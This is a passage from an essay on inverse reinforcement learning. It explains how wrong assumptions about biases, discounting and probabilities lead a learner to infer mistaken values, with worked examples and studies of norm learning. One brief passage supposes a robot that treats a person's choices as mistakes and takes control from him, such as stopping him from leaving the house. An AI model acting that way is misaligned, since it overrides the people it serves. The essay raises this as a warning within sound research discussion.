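| Is noisily rational | The best actions are always the most probable, and every action has some probability | Only the value of β is wrong |

A learner that assumes optimal behaviour cannot allow for errors, because it takes whatever the demonstrator does to be best. A learner that uses the noisily rational model can find the best behaviour whatever the pattern of mistakes, as long as the best action remains the most common one. Skalse and Abate expect that most sensible algorithms would also cope with actions that the demonstrator never takes. In a third common model, the demonstrator also values being unpredictable. A learner that uses this model can still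 rank policies correctly if it is wrong about how much the demonstrator values unpredictability, but not if it is wrong about anything else.

Human biases easily exceed these limits. Suppose Karl is about to leave for work and there is snow outside his house. Clearing it would make him ten minutes late, which breaks a norm with a weight of 1. Leaving it would endanger people until the evening, to which he gives a weight of 2.4 on reflection. But Karl is biased towards the present and counts the danger later in the day at half its weight. Otherwise he is noisily rational with β = 1. He therefore compares 1.2 with 1 and clears the snow on 55 per cent of snowy mornings. The table also shows what would happen if he gave the danger a weight of 1.6.

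| Weight of the danger on reflection | Weight he acts on | Mornings he clears the snow | Conclusion if the learner assumes noisy rationality | Conclusion if the learner assumes optimal behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 1.2 | 55% | He should clear it | Both options are equally good |
| 1.6 | 0.8 | 45% | He should go to work | Both options are equally good |

By Karl's considered values, he should clear the snow in both cases. The noisily rational learner gets the first case right, because the better action is also the more common one, but it gets the second wrong. Even in the first case, it infers a weight of 1.2 for the danger instead of 2.4. If heavier snow would make Karl 20 minutes late, which has a weight of 2, the learner would leave the snow, although the danger still matters more by Karl's considered values.

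### Wrong assumptions about time and chance

The results are worse if the learner is wrong about how the demonstrator discounts the future. Suppose a reward function gives 990 points for entering a certain room and takes away 1,000 points for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loss counts as 990 points at the time of entry, so the two cancel and do not affect the demonstrator's behaviour. With a factor of 0.98, the loss counts as only 980 points, so each visit gains 10 points, which may outweigh everything else the demonstrator cares about.

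An observer therefore can't tell from the behaviour of someone with a factor of 0.99 whether these bonuses are part of their values, but the bonuses matter under any other factor. They can also be arbitrarily large, so even a tiny error in the discount factor can lead to a large error in the inferred reward, as Skalse and Abate prove. On their scale from 0 (the same ranking of policies) to 1 (the opposite ranking), no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible, and two reward functions at that distance are almost unrelated.

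The same is true of errors about the environment. Suppose the edge of Nora's path is icy and she slips there one time in ten. A penalty of 10 for slipping then averages 1 per visit, and so does a penalty of 1.11 for staying upright. If the true chance of slipping is two in ten, the averages are 2 and 0.89. A penalty for staying upright is absurd, but a learner that considers every possible reward function has no grounds for ruling it out.

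These theorems also explain why values learned in one setting may fail in another. Even with a perfect behavioural model, a learner that considers all reward functions has no guarantee that the reward it infers will lead to good behaviour if the probabilities or the discount factor change.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can also cause large errors in the inferred reward, but Skalse and Abate's proof relies on demonstrators who hardly care what happens. If someone chooses one option 50.1 per cent of the time, a tiny error can reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate consider such demonstrators unlikely. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors, but the errors shrank as the models improved. The theorems rule out a general guarantee, but they do not show how often a learner would go badly wrong with real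 people.

### Ruling out the absurd explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is "no reason for despair". People constantly judge what others want and when others are mistaken, and these judgements often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They hope a learner with a few such assumptions could infer the rest from data.

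Very weak assumptions exclude the explanations in the table about Nora. If she acts from habit and values nothing, or gets a reward for each act, she never makes a mistake by her own values. If she is perverse, every step is a mistake. Assuming that people sometimes make mistakes, but not always, therefore excludes all three explanations. Assuming that people usually do fairly well by their own values also excludes the explanation that she longs to trample flowers. A defender of learning from behaviour can say that every inference from data needs assumptions, and that few people would dispute these.

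Assumptions this weak do not help with Karl, because they allow both a man who cares a lot about the danger and is biased towards the present, and one who cares half as much and has no bias. Researchers could ask many people whether Karl is making a mistake when he leaves the snow, and have the learner favour explanations that match their answers. This would work best where people agree. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which hearing an argument changed people's minds about which choice was rational. A learner that relied on such judgements would pick up the outlook of the people who gave them.

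Learning Karl's values by asking him also requires an assumption. The proof treats his answers as part of his behaviour, so a fixed habit could produce them, just as it could produce his walk to work. His answers are evidence of his values only if the learner assumes that he is sincere and knows what he values.

### Modelling the mistakes

Another response is to put known biases into the behavioural model. If the model included Karl's halving of later harms, the learner would double the inferred 1.2 and recover his weight of 2.4. The learner could also test for the bias. Suppose Karl's street has a rota, and on Sunday evening he must decide whether to sign up to clear the snow on Monday. The lateness and the danger are both far enough away that he halves them, so clearing is ahead by half of 1.4, or 0.7, and he signs up 67 per cent of the time. A man without the bias who gave the danger a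 weight of 1.2 would sign up 55 per cent of the time, the same rate at which he would clear the snow on Monday morning.

This test assumes that the bias has this particular form. The learner must also assume that Karl's evening choices express his values better than his morning ones. Someone might object that the morning choices show what he really cares about, and that signing up on Sunday is just a good intention. A robot that made this assumption and treated Karl's morning choices as mistakes might stop him from leaving the house. Armstrong and Mindermann warn more generally that a robot which served an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from that person.

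In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) simulated an agent that had to look at an object in one room and then walk to the matching object in a maze. At each step, the agent could forget each sighting, with a probability that the researchers varied from 0 to 1. At 0.4, the agent looked at the object several times before leaving the room, and at 0.7 it went back to check. A learner that did not account for forgetting might have inferred that the agent liked the room.

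Zhu and colleagues' program used the agent's moves to estimate how forgetful it was. After 100 steps, the average error was less than 0.01. An assistant program used these estimates to decide how to help. It mostly left alone agents with good memories, reminded moderately forgetful ones of what they had seen, and told the most forgetful ones where to go.

The program knew the agent's goal, the maze and the form of forgetting in advance, and only had to choose among eleven possible probabilities. It inferred the behavioural model from known values, which is the reverse of what IRL does. Rawat and Rust describe a similar study of professional tennis players. The researchers could infer what the players believed about their serves because they could safely assume the players wanted to win. Both studies show that an observer who knows an agent's values can learn about its behavioural model, but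 neither shows how to infer both together. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases from data before inferring rewards, but met significant practical difficulties, according to Skalse and Abate.

Current practice therefore relies on strong assumptions. According to Rawat and Rust, economists often assume that they know how people discount the future and that people have accurate beliefs about the consequences of their actions. They may also assume that they know the reward for one "anchor" action in every situation. In a grid with nine cells and four moves, there are 36 unknown rewards, but behaviour provides only 27 independent probabilities, because the four in each cell must add up to one. An anchor action removes nine unknowns, leaving 27. In a study of people reading serial fiction online, the researchers used stopping as the anchor and set its reward to zero. If researchers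 choose the wrong reward for the anchor, the model still fits the behaviour perfectly but may wrongly predict what people will do when conditions change.

Such methods can still be useful. Barnes and colleagues (2024) inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Some predictions also hold for every reward function that fits the data, so researchers can rely on them without knowing which function is right. Designers can build a good navigation app without knowing why people avoid a road, but they need to know more about people's reasons to build a robot that decides which of two norms it may override.

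### Restricting the list of norms

A learner can also avoid many of these problems by considering only a short list of plausible norms. If the list for the park contains only "reach the bench" and "stay off the flower bed", the learner cannot attribute to Nora a separate reward for every step. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such restrictions can remove the cases on which their negative results depend. For instance, if only one event can carry a reward, an error in the discount factor no longer affects which behaviour is best.

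The housekeeper who waited through a two-step phone call shows how much a short list of norms can help. Her choice implies that noise counts at least 1.99 times as much as dirt if the discount factor is 0.99, and at least 1.9 times as much if it is 0.9. A fairly large error in the factor changes the bound by less than 5 per cent because the list contains no norm that could act like the bonuses for entering and leaving a room. But a short list doesn't correct for a demonstrator's bias. Karl has only two norms, and a learner with exactly those two on its list would still get their weights wrong.

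Inverse norm conflict resolution, the method that Kasenberg and Scheutz tested in the grid world, combines a short list of norms with a fixed model of behaviour. The list rules out a separate reward for each act. The norm weights must add up to one, which rules out a demonstrator that values nothing. The model rules out habit and perversity as explanations of the behaviour, because it assumes that the demonstrator tries to keep its weighted violation cost low.

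In the grid-world test, only this last assumption, that the demonstrator was trying to keep its norms, ruled out the reversed values. Those values were on the list because the distraction norms were the exact opposites of the demonstrator's norms. An agent that held these opposite norms and tried to break them as much as possible would have behaved exactly like the demonstrator. With a person, the assumption would usually be safe, unlike the method's assumptions about perfect planning and duration.

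Restricting the weights can also make a learner less tolerant of errors. Skalse and Abate show that a wrong β does not affect the ranking of policies, because the learner can compensate by multiplying all the rewards by the same number. Kasenberg and Scheutz's learner cannot do this, because its weights must add up to one. In the fourth run, where the demonstrator was more consistent than the learner assumed, a learner with a free scale could have made all the weights larger. Kasenberg and Scheutz's learner had to change the ratios between the weights instead, which led it to wrongly disfavour the good cell.
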